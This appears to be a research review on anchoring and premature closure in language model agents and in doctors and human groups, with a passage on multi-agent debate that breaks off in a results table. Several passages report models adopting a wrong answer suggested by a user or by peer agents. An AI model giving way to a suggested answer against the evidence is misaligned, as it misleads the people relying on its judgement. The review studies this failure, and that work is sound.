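# Do groups of language model agents correct or entrench an early wrong answer?

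## What anchoring, premature closure and group discussion mean for language models

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Developers often give the same question to several copies of a model, or to several different models, and let them read and discuss one another's answers. Each running copy, with its own prompt and answer, is an agent. Developers hope that one agent will catch another's mistake, but the whole group may instead settle on whatever answer came up first. Some researchers find that discussion corrects early errors, some that it entrenches them, and others that it adds little to counting the agents' first answers.

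### A wrong first diagnosis

Medicine has useful terms for this problem, such as anchoring. *Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications* (Etchells, 2015) describes a 61-year-old man who saw his doctor after a month of burning pain and numbness in his left foot. The doctor diagnosed peripheral neuropathy, which is damage to the nerves of the limbs, and referred him to a foot specialist. Over two months, the man made six more visits to the same doctor or to urgent care with worsening pain. Each time, the staff repeated the diagnosis and the referral, and nobody recorded a full examination of the leg. The likely cause was a narrowing artery. By the time a hospital scan showed that the artery was completely blocked, the leg was starved of blood. Surgeons eventually had to amputate it above the knee.

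The diagnosis went wrong in two ways. At the first visit, the doctor never listed poor blood flow as a possible cause, although about 15% of primary care patients with foot pain have it. This is premature closure, which means accepting an answer and ending the search for alternatives before gathering or checking the evidence. Over the next two months, the pain got worse and stayed in one foot, whereas neuropathy usually affects both, but the diagnosis did not change. This is anchoring, which means giving early information or an early answer more weight than the later evidence warrants.

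Anchoring and premature closure occur together so often that medical writers sometimes merge them. A table of biases on PSNet, the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists them as one. But they can occur separately. If the man had never come back, his doctor would have closed the case too early without anchoring, because there would have been no later evidence to underweight. A doctor could also anchor without closing the case early, by ordering every available test and reading each result as another sign of neuropathy.

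Language models show both anchoring and premature closure, and the two can occur separately. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from half of their multiple-choice medical questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. On one question set, the models still picked an option for 55 to 81% of the questions that had no correct one. They had been given no early hint, so this was premature closure without anchoring.

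*CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark of simulated patients with several illnesses at once, gives an example of the opposite. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 questioned patients with two equally severe illnesses, it was about twice as likely to find the illness whose symptoms opened the conversation as the other one. In another experiment, the researchers prevented the model from stopping on its own and had it continue for up to twenty questions. Its diagnoses then included an average of 1.3 of the two illnesses, and the extra questions had mostly added wrong diagnoses.

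Both patterns appear in one experiment from *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026). Xiao and Yu gave ten models a small search tool over invented documents, so that no model could know the answer beforehand. The first page of results held one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and they varied which came first. When the wrong document came first, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the trials where it didn't open the right document, and in none of the 58 where it did. In the same condition, MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the right document but still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of the trials where it did so. Getting an agent to read more might well help in the Opus case, but it would do little for MiniMax, which had usually read the right document already.

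### Where a group's anchor comes from

In a group, an anchor can come from a misleading cue in the case description that every agent reads, from an agent's own first answer, or from other agents' answers.

A shared anchor is a misleading cue or prior belief that pulls every member of a group toward the same wrong answer. A cue in the case itself is the hardest for the group to notice, because every member has it. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models rate the urgency of emergency patients from a growing transcript of the nurse's interview. The first four turns contain the chief complaint, the patient's stated reason for coming in, and the ratings after those turns were about as good as they ever got. The four models whose probabilities could be read gave the correct rating a lower probability as more evidence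 came in. The six models agreed with one another more than with the correct ratings. On conversations written by clinicians, a majority vote across all six did worse with more of the conversation than with the complaint alone. None of the models saw another's answer, yet they tended to make the same mistakes.

The trouble in that study may come from the complaint's content as much as from its early position. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end of the conversation, the scores returned to their usual level once it appeared. Similarly, in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that a distracting detail lowered medical students' accuracy even at the end of a case.

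Evidence on whether an agent sticks to its own first answer is harder to interpret. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 blood cancer cases in three rounds, with new test results available in each. In 323 pairings of a model with a case, the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and 212 of these were still not fully right at the end. But the later rounds also required a more specific diagnosis. Of 307 first diagnoses that were right, 156 lost full marks by the end, mostly because the model kept the correct disease and missed its subtype. So the 212 must include some cases where the model changed its first answer but fell short of the stricter standard. Results also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next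 80B corrected one of 14.

The closest single-agent evidence on how peers' answers affect a model comes from tests in which someone else supplies the hypothesis. When Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points in both GPT-5.6 models they tested but did not detectably fall in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had another agent set the anchor. Seller agents opened with a high price, and the buyer agents ended up paying more with all four models tested. Because a seller is an opponent, a colleague's answer may have a stronger or weaker effect than an opening price.

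These sources need to be distinguished because a remedy for one can leave another in place. If agents answer before they see each other's answers, no peer can influence the first answers, but every agent has still read the misleading cue. Giving the case to a fresh agent removes the old answer but passes on the cue. Changing how the case is presented can weaken the cue. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, document order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models once the researchers supplied all the evidence in full at the outset. But that change would not help an agent that gives way to four confident peers. Conformity, which means adopting the answer peers display because they display it, whatever their reasons, needs a separate remedy.

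### How a discussion runs

Most experiments follow the same basic procedure.

1. In the blind round, each agent receives the question and answers it without seeing the others, usually with its reasoning written out.
2. In each discussion round, the program copies the other agents' latest answers into every agent's prompt, often with the reasoning, and asks for an answer again. The agent may keep its answer or revise it. This goes on for a fixed number of rounds, commonly two or three, or until all agree.
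3. The group's answer is the most common one in the last round, or a separate agent acting as chair reads the discussion and decides.

Many papers call this multi-agent debate, although the agents don't have to defend a side. Adversarial debate is instead an oversight scheme in which two models argue opposite sides before a separate judge.

The variants change which anchors can influence an agent. Each agent may read every other agent's answer, only its neighbours' answers, or only a summary, and the answers may come with or without names and stated confidence. Some designs skip the blind round and let agents speak in turn, so every agent after the first sees an earlier answer before giving its own. Designers may also assign roles, such as a critic who must object, or a cardiologist and a neurologist who look at the same patient. A role changes what an agent attends to, but agents that are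 all copies of one model still share that model's prior beliefs.

Some systems have a supervisor, another agent that reads each round and either calls for more discussion or ends it. Agreement is the obvious signal to stop on, though an unreliable one, because agents with a shared anchor may agree in the blind round, before they see each other's answers. Ending the discussion at that point adds premature closure to the anchoring.

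### How strongly single models anchor

A group can only discuss the answers its members bring, so it matters how easily one model anchors on its own. In the classic test, the experimenter asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then asks how many it has, and repeats both questions with a different number, or anchor. The anchoring index is the gap between the median answers after the high and low anchors, divided by the gap between the anchors. If anchors of 500 and 2,500 produce median answers of 1,000 and 1,800, the index is 800 / 2,000, or 0.4. An index of zero means the anchors had no effect. Human subjects typically score around 0.4 to 0.6.

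Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, ran this test on eleven models, along with a second test in which the number had nothing to do with the question. They found clear anchoring on 22 to 61% of the questions, depending on the model. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, showed that a passing remark that a slot machine stopped on some number shifted the answers of four small models. The size of the shift differed several-fold between the Qwen and Llama families.

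Such figures deserve less weight than their precision suggests. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested nine models in 2,430 set-ups that differed in the model, the framing of the prompt, the distance and delivery of the anchor, the question, and the treatment of outliers. The index ran from below zero, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, depending on which defensible set-up they chose. Comparisons that hold everything else fixed are more trustworthy than any overall rate. In one such comparison, from the experiment with search results, listing the wrong document first raised adoption of the wrong answer by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models, most of them recent. The low end of that range also needs some care, because GLM-5, which had the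 smallest effect, declined to choose an answer in 89% of its trials.

Step-by-step reasoning helps in some of these tests. The two reasoning models in Huang and colleagues' comparison had the lowest rates, 22% and 25%, though GPT-4o was close behind at 27% without extended reasoning. In Takenami and colleagues' price negotiations, the reasoning model QwQ lost less to a high opening price than Qwen2.5, the model it is based on. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 lost as much as GPT-4o until the researchers warned it about the tactic, and then it lost less.

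The benefit of reasoning mostly disappears in emergency triage. When Srirag and colleagues switched on the models' reasoning modes, one small model improved slightly and the four larger ones got worse. Taking the most common of five answers from the same model did not help the larger models either. Reasoning may let a model discount a number or price that it can recognise as irrelevant or a ploy. But a chief complaint is real evidence, and the model has to work out how far the later evidence should outweigh it.

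### Measuring what the discussion adds

A flip is a change in an agent's answer between rounds. A flip from wrong to right is a correction, and a flip from right to wrong is a corruption. Agents also flip from one wrong answer to another, which does not change accuracy.

Counting corrections alone flatters any group that starts out badly, because it has more errors to correct. Let p be the share of blind-round answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that discussion corrects, and k the share of right answers that it corrupts. Then

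accuracy after discussion = p(1 − k) + (1 − p)r,

and discussion raises accuracy only if (1 − p)r is larger than pk. Suppose it corrects 30% of wrong answers and corrupts 10% of right ones. A group that starts at 50% accuracy climbs to 60%. A group that starts at 80% slips to 78%, with exactly the same rates. Two experiments can therefore disagree about whether discussion works merely because one used harder questions.

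The group's verdict should be counted separately from individual agents' answers. If four of five agents are right, correcting the fifth doesn't change the verdict, but in a group split three to two, one agent changing its answer can reverse it. The most relevant cases for studying an early wrong answer are those in which most agents were wrong in the blind round. Average accuracy can hide these cases because it may rise on questions that most agents already had right, even if the group never recovers from a wrong majority.

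Corrections and corruptions describe what changed during the discussion. To find out whether the discussion deserves the credit, researchers need comparisons.

The simplest comparison is with a single model that answers once. If the group is no more accurate, the extra agents were unnecessary unless they helped in some other way. If the group is more accurate, the reason may be only that it made five attempts instead of one.

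A majority vote tests that explanation. It takes the most common answer from the blind round and skips the discussion, so it keeps the benefit of pooling, which comes from scattered individual mistakes cancelling out. If a discussion beats the vote, pooling the agents' first answers cannot explain the difference. A fair comparison also gives both methods the same amount of computing. Five agents that answer in a blind round and two discussion rounds produce fifteen answers, so the vote should count fifteen blind answers.

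The agents may also have improved simply because they had another attempt at the question, and might have done so without discussion. To test this, researchers can ask a single model to reconsider for as many rounds as the group had, showing it only its own earlier answer. But reconsidering can do harm. When Huang and colleagues gave two small models an extra turn to refine their answers, the share of questions with clear anchoring rose from 35% to 38% in one and from 40% to 48% in the other. A group might outperform the single model only because discussion does less harm, which is a reason to report the single model's first answer alongside its second.

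## What research on doctors and human groups found

Medical researchers and psychologists studied early wrong answers long before language models could be tested. Some studied how a single doctor settles on the wrong diagnosis. Others put people in groups and observed whether discussion corrected a member's mistake or spread it to the others.

### How often doctors close a case too early

Medical papers on premature closure often cite *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), which studied 100 diagnostic errors by internists, drawn from autopsies, hospital quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury to the patient, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed the records and, where possible, interviewed the doctors. They found no fault in seven cases and counted 548 contributing factors in the other 93, about six per case.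 Problems in the organisation, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of cases, and problems in the doctor's thinking to 74%. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Lack of knowledge was rare, and *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) put its share at about 3%.

A collection of errors can't show how dangerous premature closure is, because it leaves out the doctors who stopped early and were right. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) included successes in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*. They reviewed videos of 25 first-year doctors handling 70 simulated emergencies, with a mannequin as the patient and actors as the staff. Two assessors saw premature closure in 79% of the sessions and anchoring in 76%, yet the doctors reached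 the right diagnosis in 85%. Anchoring was associated with slower diagnosis and with premature closure. Stopping early seems to have been normal for these doctors, and most of the time they still reached the right diagnosis.

Hindsight is a problem for both studies, because an assessor who knows the answer can easily see which alternatives a doctor skipped. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, avoided this by counting the tests that doctors ordered. They used records of 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who came in short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Before the doctor sees a patient, a triage nurse types in a short reason for the visit. The nurse's note mentioned heart failure in only 4.1% of the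 visits, although every patient had the condition.

Ly and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients and compared visits to the same doctor. When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested for a clot about a third less often (8.8% of visits against 13.4%), and about 15 minutes later when they did test. They were also more likely to order blood tests that check for worsening heart failure (78% of visits against 71%). These patients were no less likely to have a clot, since doctors had diagnosed one within 30 days in 1.2% of them and 1.1% of the others. But doctors found fewer clots during the emergency visit itself when the note mentioned heart failure.

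The difference in testing is based on thousands of visits, but the delay in diagnosis is based on very few clots. About 4,400 notes mentioned heart failure, and at the unadjusted rate of 0.05%, doctors found about two clots in those patients while they were in the emergency department. At the other patients' rate, they would have found ten or eleven. The patients whose notes mentioned heart failure also differed from the others in having had it longer and more severely, and they may have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart was acting up again. Ly and colleagues could not rule that out. Either way, the doctors adopted an early hypothesis from someone else, much as an agent might adopt a peer's answer.

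### Is premature closure a bias or the result of one?

Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe premature closure directly. They gave 58 medical students twelve written cases, some with a distracting detail at the start, some with one at the end and some with none. In one case, a man had cirrhosis of the liver, and the distracting detail was an operation for prostate cancer five years before. A student who diagnosed a return of the cancer had followed the distraction. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the computer recorded how long each student spent on each screen.

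When the distracting detail came at the start, the students' average score fell from 0.27 to 0.11 out of 1, and they read about 11% faster. When it came at the end, their reading time did not differ reliably from normal. Al Essa and colleagues interpret the faster reading as the first direct measurement of premature closure. On their account, a misleading detail suggests a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor becomes confident in it and so cuts the search short. They therefore reject the common view that premature closure is itself a bias.

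The reading times support only part of this account. When the distracting detail came at the end of a case, the students did not read measurably faster, and the detail did less harm than at the start but still lowered the average score to 0.17. The wrong diagnoses it suggested made up 33% of answers when it came first, 30% when it came last and 13% when it was absent. So the students could be misled without cutting their reading short. Al Essa and colleagues also concede that the faster readers may have been looking for confirmation of their first idea, which is a different fault from ending the search. The students were also told to work as quickly as possible and that the first impression is often correct, which may have encouraged the behaviour the experiment was meant to detect.

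Mamede, Zandbergen and Carvalho Filho gave hospital residents cases with and without distracting features. The residents took longer over the distracting cases and felt less confident about them, apparently because they sensed that something was wrong. The extra time did not explain who got the cases right, because residents with more knowledge and those with less spent about equally long on them. The best predictor of success was knowing which findings distinguish similar diseases.

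The main evidence for the argument that lack of knowledge matters more than faulty reasoning is a 2020 experiment by Mamede and colleagues. First, 62 residents judged a set of cases that included inflammatory bowel disease. They then diagnosed new cases that looked similar but had other causes, such as coeliac disease. Finally, they took a knowledge test in which they had two seconds per item to say whether a finding belonged to a disease. Over the four cases that resembled earlier ones, the less knowledgeable half gave the earlier, wrong diagnosis 0.97 times on average and the more knowledgeable half 0.35 times. Both halves took about 79 seconds per case.

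The residents' knowledge was not randomly assigned, so the two halves may have differed in other ways. The bias was also weak. Even among the less knowledgeable residents, having just seen a similar disease raised these errors only from 0.61 to 0.97, which was not statistically significant. *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* provides better evidence that knowledge protects doctors. In this randomised experiment, 91 Brazilian residents practised telling similar diseases apart a week before the researchers tried to bias them. Mamede and colleagues report that the practice made residents less susceptible to the bias.

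All this is hard to reconcile with the 3% of errors that Graber and colleagues attributed to missing knowledge. One explanation is that missing knowledge looks like premature closure to an observer, since a doctor who doesn't know a disease cannot consider it. In *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) had more evidence than case records provide, because they tracked which test results 88 students opened and had them explain each diagnosis in writing. They attributed 40% of the 304 wrong diagnoses to missing knowledge or skills, such as reading an electrocardiogram, and only 10% to premature closure.

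Braun and colleagues also object to the knowledge explanation. If ignorance caused premature closure, they argue, it should fade as doctors learn more, yet it accounts for a larger share of experienced doctors' errors than of students' errors. But when doctors stop making mistakes out of ignorance, every other cause accounts for a larger share of the errors that remain, even if none has become more frequent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, seems justified in concluding that biases and knowledge gaps contribute to a similar degree, and that training doctors only to resist bias has had inconsistent benefits.

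The dispute matters for groups because the cause of a doctor's error affects which colleagues can help correct it. If the doctor has stopped looking too early, a colleague who knows no more might still help by asking what else it could be. But if the doctor doesn't know the finding that separates two diseases, only a colleague who does can help.

### Pooling diagnoses without discussion

The simplest way to use several doctors is to collect their diagnoses without letting them confer. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, did this with 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform, for which 2,069 doctors and medical students had independently submitted ranked lists of diagnoses. The researchers gave a first choice 1 point, a second 1/2 and a third 1/3, then added up the points for each disease.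 With this method, a disease can top the pooled list even if nobody thought it the most likely. If three doctors each put a different disease first and all put heart failure second, heart failure scores 1.5 and each first choice scores 1.

Single users had the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.5% of cases, and groups of nine did in 85.6%. Even groups of two gained 12.5 percentage points over single users. Pairs of non-specialists also beat single specialists on cases from the specialists' own field, 77.7% to 66.3%. Groups of nine still beat individuals by about 20 points under stricter scoring, where each person contributed one diagnosis and only the winning diagnosis counted.

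Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, found that pooling doctors' answers was less reliable in the experiment where individual doctors were less accurate. They simulated groups of three to nine by combining British general practitioners' answers from two earlier experiments, mainly by majority vote. In the experiment with written cases, the average doctor was right 63% of the time, and the vote was more accurate than the average doctor in eight of nine cases. In the other experiment, doctors questioned actors playing patients. The average doctor was right only 48% of the time, and the vote was less accurate than the average doctor in five of twelve cases. Deferring to the most senior member of the group generally lowered accuracy, while deferring to the most confident helped slightly in one experiment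 and not at all in the other.

Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose five people choose independently between two answers. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, but that falls to 32% if each is right only 40% of the time. With many possible answers, the most common answer can be right even when most people are wrong, as long as they are wrong in different ways. If 40% of doctors name the right disease and the rest divide evenly among four wrong ones, the right disease easily gets the most votes in a large group, but it loses if the other 60% all name the same wrong disease.

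A shared anchor makes people wrong in the same way. In Al Essa and colleagues' experiment, when cases lacked the distracting detail, the right diagnosis was about twice as common among students as the wrong ones the detail would have suggested. When the detail came at the start, those wrong diagnoses were three times as common as the right one. The experiment didn't pool the students' answers, but these averages suggest that a vote would tend to favor the right diagnosis in the plain cases and a wrong one when the detail came first.

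Some of the doctors in Blanchard and colleagues' data had a computer program that listed possible diagnoses. When they saw the list before gathering information, the average doctor's accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on the written cases and from 48% to 57% with the actors. Voting raised accuracy further, and the list improved the vote more in larger groups. When doctors saw the list only after giving a preliminary diagnosis, its benefit did not grow with group size. This fits the idea that alternatives help more before doctors form a first answer, though the experiments were not designed to test that.

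### What people leave out when they talk

Pooling people's conclusions leaves out the facts behind them. Discussion should do better when people know different things, and in 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether it does. They had groups of four students choose one of three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best given all the information. When every member had all of it, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member was told only some of the best candidate's strengths and so had no reason to prefer him, although the members together still had all the information. Only 18% of those groups chose him. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone has point to one answer but the facts scattered among the members would, if combined, point to a better one.

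Stasser and Titus's explanation doesn't require anyone to hide anything. If each person who knows a fact has a probability p of mentioning it, a fact known to n people comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person in a group of three has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. The group therefore spends most of its time on what everyone already knew.

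Groups go wrong partly because members leave facts out, but also because members anchor on their own first answers. In 2003, Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt gave people working alone all the facts that a full group discussion would have revealed. Many still kept the choice they had made on partial information, because they gave more weight to facts that agreed with it. Better sharing would not fix this. A 2012 review of 65 hidden-profile studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had everything.

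In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave three-person teams of physicians two invented cases, with some facts known to all three and the rest divided among them. These teams, too, were more likely to discuss the shared facts than the unshared ones, and they brought up the shared facts earlier. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) found the same pattern in a second paper, also titled *Diagnosing groups*, and the teams that brought out more of the unshared facts made more accurate diagnoses.

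Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, used a set-up more like a hospital ward. Each of their 24 teams had a resident, an intern and a third-year medical student, who separately watched different versions of a filmed interview with an actor playing the patient. Again the teams talked more about what everyone had seen than about what only some had seen. According to a review by Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues (2019), *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, the teams were less likely to get a case right when members had incomplete information, and the members' experience made no significant difference. The review also concludes that teams do better when someone tells them to share what they know.

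Radcliffe and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Wolf Hautz and colleagues in which 88 medical students diagnosed simulated cases, some alone and some in pairs. The pairs were more accurate and more confident, but their confidence did not depend on whether they were right.

It is less clear whether talking made the pairs more accurate. Hautz and colleagues compared them with students working alone, but Barnett and colleagues' pairs also beat single users, and those pairs never talked. A fair test would compare the pairs who talked with the combined ranked lists of two students who did not. Of the fifteen studies in Radcliffe and colleagues' review, only Hautz's compared group work with individual work. There is surprisingly little evidence on whether the discussion in case conferences, which hospitals hold every day, improves on the opinions people bring to it.

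### Giving way to a majority

People in a discussion learn about each other's opinions as well as each other's knowledge. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch tested the effect of others' opinions on a question with an obvious answer. A college student sat in a group of seven to nine and said which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Everyone else in the group was working for Asch. On twelve of the eighteen rounds, they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the student's turn. Students working alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. When the group gave a wrong answer, students went along with it 37% of the time, and about three quarters of them did so at least once.

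The majority didn't have to be large. With one opponent, students hardly ever gave way. With two they did so 14% of the time, and with three 32%, and adding more people made little further difference. When one other person in the group gave the right answer, students gave way only about a quarter as often. (Later experiments suggest that a sincere dissenter does more for a group than someone assigned to object.)

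Some of the students in Asch's experiments said afterwards that they believed the majority. Others knew it was wrong but did not want to stand out. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard separated these two motives by putting people in closed booths, where nobody could tell who had given which answer. People still went along with the majority, but less often. Some of the effect therefore comes from embarrassment, and some from treating other people's answers as evidence.

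Treating other people's answers as evidence is often sensible, but Asch's experiment could not show this. He arranged for the majority to be wrong whenever it disagreed with the student, who could see the right answer, so giving way could only be a corruption, a change from right to wrong. On a hard question where the majority is usually right, the same readiness to give way would produce mostly corrections. Asch's experiment showed that people change their answers because others disagree, but it could not measure how often that makes a group worse off.

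In hospitals, rank and exhaustion add to the pressure to agree. Residents interviewed for *Medical residents' perceptions of group biases in medical decision making* (Choi, Mhaimeed and colleagues, 2024) named pressure from other staff, lack of time and working the day after a night on call as obstacles to good group decisions. These are the residents' own impressions, and the study did not measure how many diagnoses suffered. Still, junior doctors have reasons to keep quiet that a student comparing line lengths among strangers does not have.

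### Whether groups anchor less than their members

Studies have found mixed results on whether groups are less susceptible than individuals to anchoring, the pull of a misleading starting number. In 1997, Glen Whyte and James Sebenius found groups as susceptible as individuals in a negotiation task. In 2018, Lukas Meub and Till Proeger found groups less anchored on some tasks and equally anchored on others, and in the same year Tim de Wilde and colleagues again found clear anchoring in groups. These experiments usually give the whole group the same anchor, so every member has been influenced by it and none is in a good position to point it out.

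Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) tracked the effect of an anchor over 25 rounds of estimates in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*. In each round, 600 people in online groups of four estimated the temperature of a room. Everyone could see a thermometer that always showed the true value, though the instructions warned that it might be unreliable. The scale had no units and the temperature could be anywhere from 50 to 250, so many true readings looked far too hot for a room. From the second round on, people also saw the other members' previous estimates.

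Group members' first estimates, made before they had seen anyone else's, were 14 to 18 points too low on average. To measure a group's shared anchor, the researchers averaged its four members' first errors, so that one person's high guess could cancel another's low one. This average was smaller than the typical individual error, but it predicted a person's later error much better than that person's own first error did, with regression coefficients of 0.59 and 0.16.

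The finding shows that a bias which survives averaging tends to last, but not how much of its persistence comes from the group. The shared anchor includes the person's own first error. When Salahshour and colleagues used only the other three members' errors, these still predicted later error, but no longer clearly better than the person's own. All four members were also looking at the same thermometer. A reading of 230 would make everyone start low and would probably keep them low even if they never saw one another's estimates. An average of four people's guesses measures that shared bias more accurately than one person's guess does.

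The round-by-round changes are better evidence of the group's influence. When messages arrived unaltered, people moved about a quarter of the way toward their peers' average each round, and the thermometer had only a small further effect. These groups closely agreed on a wrong value in 16% of their rounds, and just over half did so at least once, even though the right answer was on the screen throughout.

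Salahshour and colleagues also altered the estimates that group members saw from one another. In some groups, each member saw a slightly different alteration, while in the rest everyone saw the same altered number. The groups that saw the same numbers spent 22% of their rounds agreed on a wrong value, compared with 10% for the groups with separate alterations. People in both kinds of group gave their peers' estimates about the same weight, so they weren't more gullible when everyone saw the same error. Shared errors pushed the whole group the same way, whereas separate errors tended to cancel out. Individual estimates were not reliably more or less accurate under either kind of alteration than with unaltered messages. The comparison is still useful for agents because discussion programs usually copy the same text into every agent's prompt, so an error in a circulated summary reaches all of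 them.

### What to expect from agents

If agents behaved like people, voting would help on questions where they make different mistakes and do harm where the same cue misleads most of them. Discussion would help most when one agent had a fact or an argument that the others lacked. Agents that started from the same anchor would mostly agree, and would probably treat that agreement as further evidence. The human studies give little reason to expect discussion alone to correct a group that starts with a wrong majority.

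Agents might behave differently from doctors for several reasons, which would not all have the same effect. The most important is that the members of an agent group are often copies of one model. Doctors have trained in different places and seen different patients, so a resident who doesn't know how to tell two diseases apart may well work with someone who does. Copies of a model have the same gaps in knowledge, so if such gaps cause many of the errors that look like premature closure, asking another copy to think again will leave those errors in place. Copies should also gain less from voting than the doctors in Barnett and colleagues' study did, because they are more likely to make the same mistakes. Even different models may share many mistakes, as the six in Srirag and colleagues' triage study did.

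In the usual experiment, all the agents also read the same case, so there is no hidden profile to miss. This removes one way for discussion to fail, but also one of the best reasons for having it. The agents can still exchange reasoning, and one may have noticed a mistake that the others missed. If designers give the agents different documents, Stasser and Titus's work applies directly. Agents have an advantage here, because a program can make each one post everything it has read, whereas a doctor in a meeting mentions what comes to mind. But Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's subjects had all the facts and still favoured their first choice, so complete sharing may not be enough.

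Agents don't get tired after a night on call, and they have no senior colleague who can affect their careers. They should therefore lack the conformity that comes from embarrassment, unless training has given them a habit of agreeing that has the same effect. They can still conform by treating other agents' answers as evidence. Designers can also unintentionally reintroduce rank, for instance by labelling one agent as the expert or letting a chair make the final decision. The general practitioners' results are a reason to avoid this, since deferring to the most senior doctor did worse than a plain vote.

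Salahshour and colleagues also ran the temperature task with agents based on OpenAI's GPT models. Like people, the agents became less confident when the messages were noisy. But they did not share the human tendency to guess too low, and showing every agent the same altered numbers did not harm them as it harmed people. A room temperature of 200 degrees seems absurd to people, but these agents were evidently readier to accept it. Presumably a model can also fall for a cue that people would ignore. Researchers therefore have to test a particular model to find out which cues anchor it.

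## The case that discussion corrects early errors

Some researchers argue that a model working alone defends its first answer, and that other agents can supply objections and alternatives it would not think of alone. The misled agent would be like a doctor who settled on a diagnosis too early and needed a colleague to ask about other possibilities. The argument dates from 2023, and its first tests mostly used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Since then, researchers have tried the idea on real misdiagnoses and built medical systems around it.

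### Why a model might need peers

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, called the problem "degeneration of thought". They argue that once a model is confident in an answer, asking it to reflect produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. They attribute this to the model checking its answer with the same biases that produced it, resisting changing its answer, and getting no outside feedback on what it missed. They expected a second agent to help with all three.

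One of their examples is a puzzle about two circles. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls once around the outside of it. How many times does A turn? The right answer is four, because A's centre travels around a circle with four times A's radius. The model gave the tempting answer of three, which is the ratio of B's circumference to A's. When it reflected, it wrote that it had understood the problem, used the correct formula and calculated correctly, and it kept its answer. In the debate, the opposing agent pointed out the extra turn that A makes by going around B, and the judge chose four.

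This system differs from the usual discussion procedure. Two agents speak in turn, the second is told to disagree with the first, and a third acts as judge. The format is an adversarial debate, but Liang and colleagues used it to answer questions rather than to oversee another system.

To show that lone models get stuck, the researchers ran debates and self-reflections for five rounds and marked by hand whether each answer disagreed with the one before. The reflecting model seldom disagreed with itself, which supports their argument. The debaters disagreed much more, but this is weak evidence because the prompt told one of them to disagree. Both debaters were normally copies of the same model, so that model could already produce the idea that solved the circle puzzle. The instruction to disagree may have led to the idea, in which case a lone model with similar instructions might have found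 it too.

Telling a lone model to keep looking doesn't always work, even with recent models. In the *CLIMB* experiments on patients with two illnesses, the models often missed the second illness although they were prompted not to stop at one.

### The first results

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced what is now the usual discussion procedure. Its experiments mainly used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. The table gives the percentage of right answers in these experiments and in Liang and colleagues' test on 200 trick questions like the circle puzzle.

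| Questions | Source | One answer | Lone model after reflecting | Majority vote | Discussion or debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Du and colleagues | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School maths problems | Du and colleagues | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | Du and colleagues | 63.9 | 57.7 | not tested | 71.1 |
| Trick questions | Liang and colleagues | 26.0 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 37.0 |

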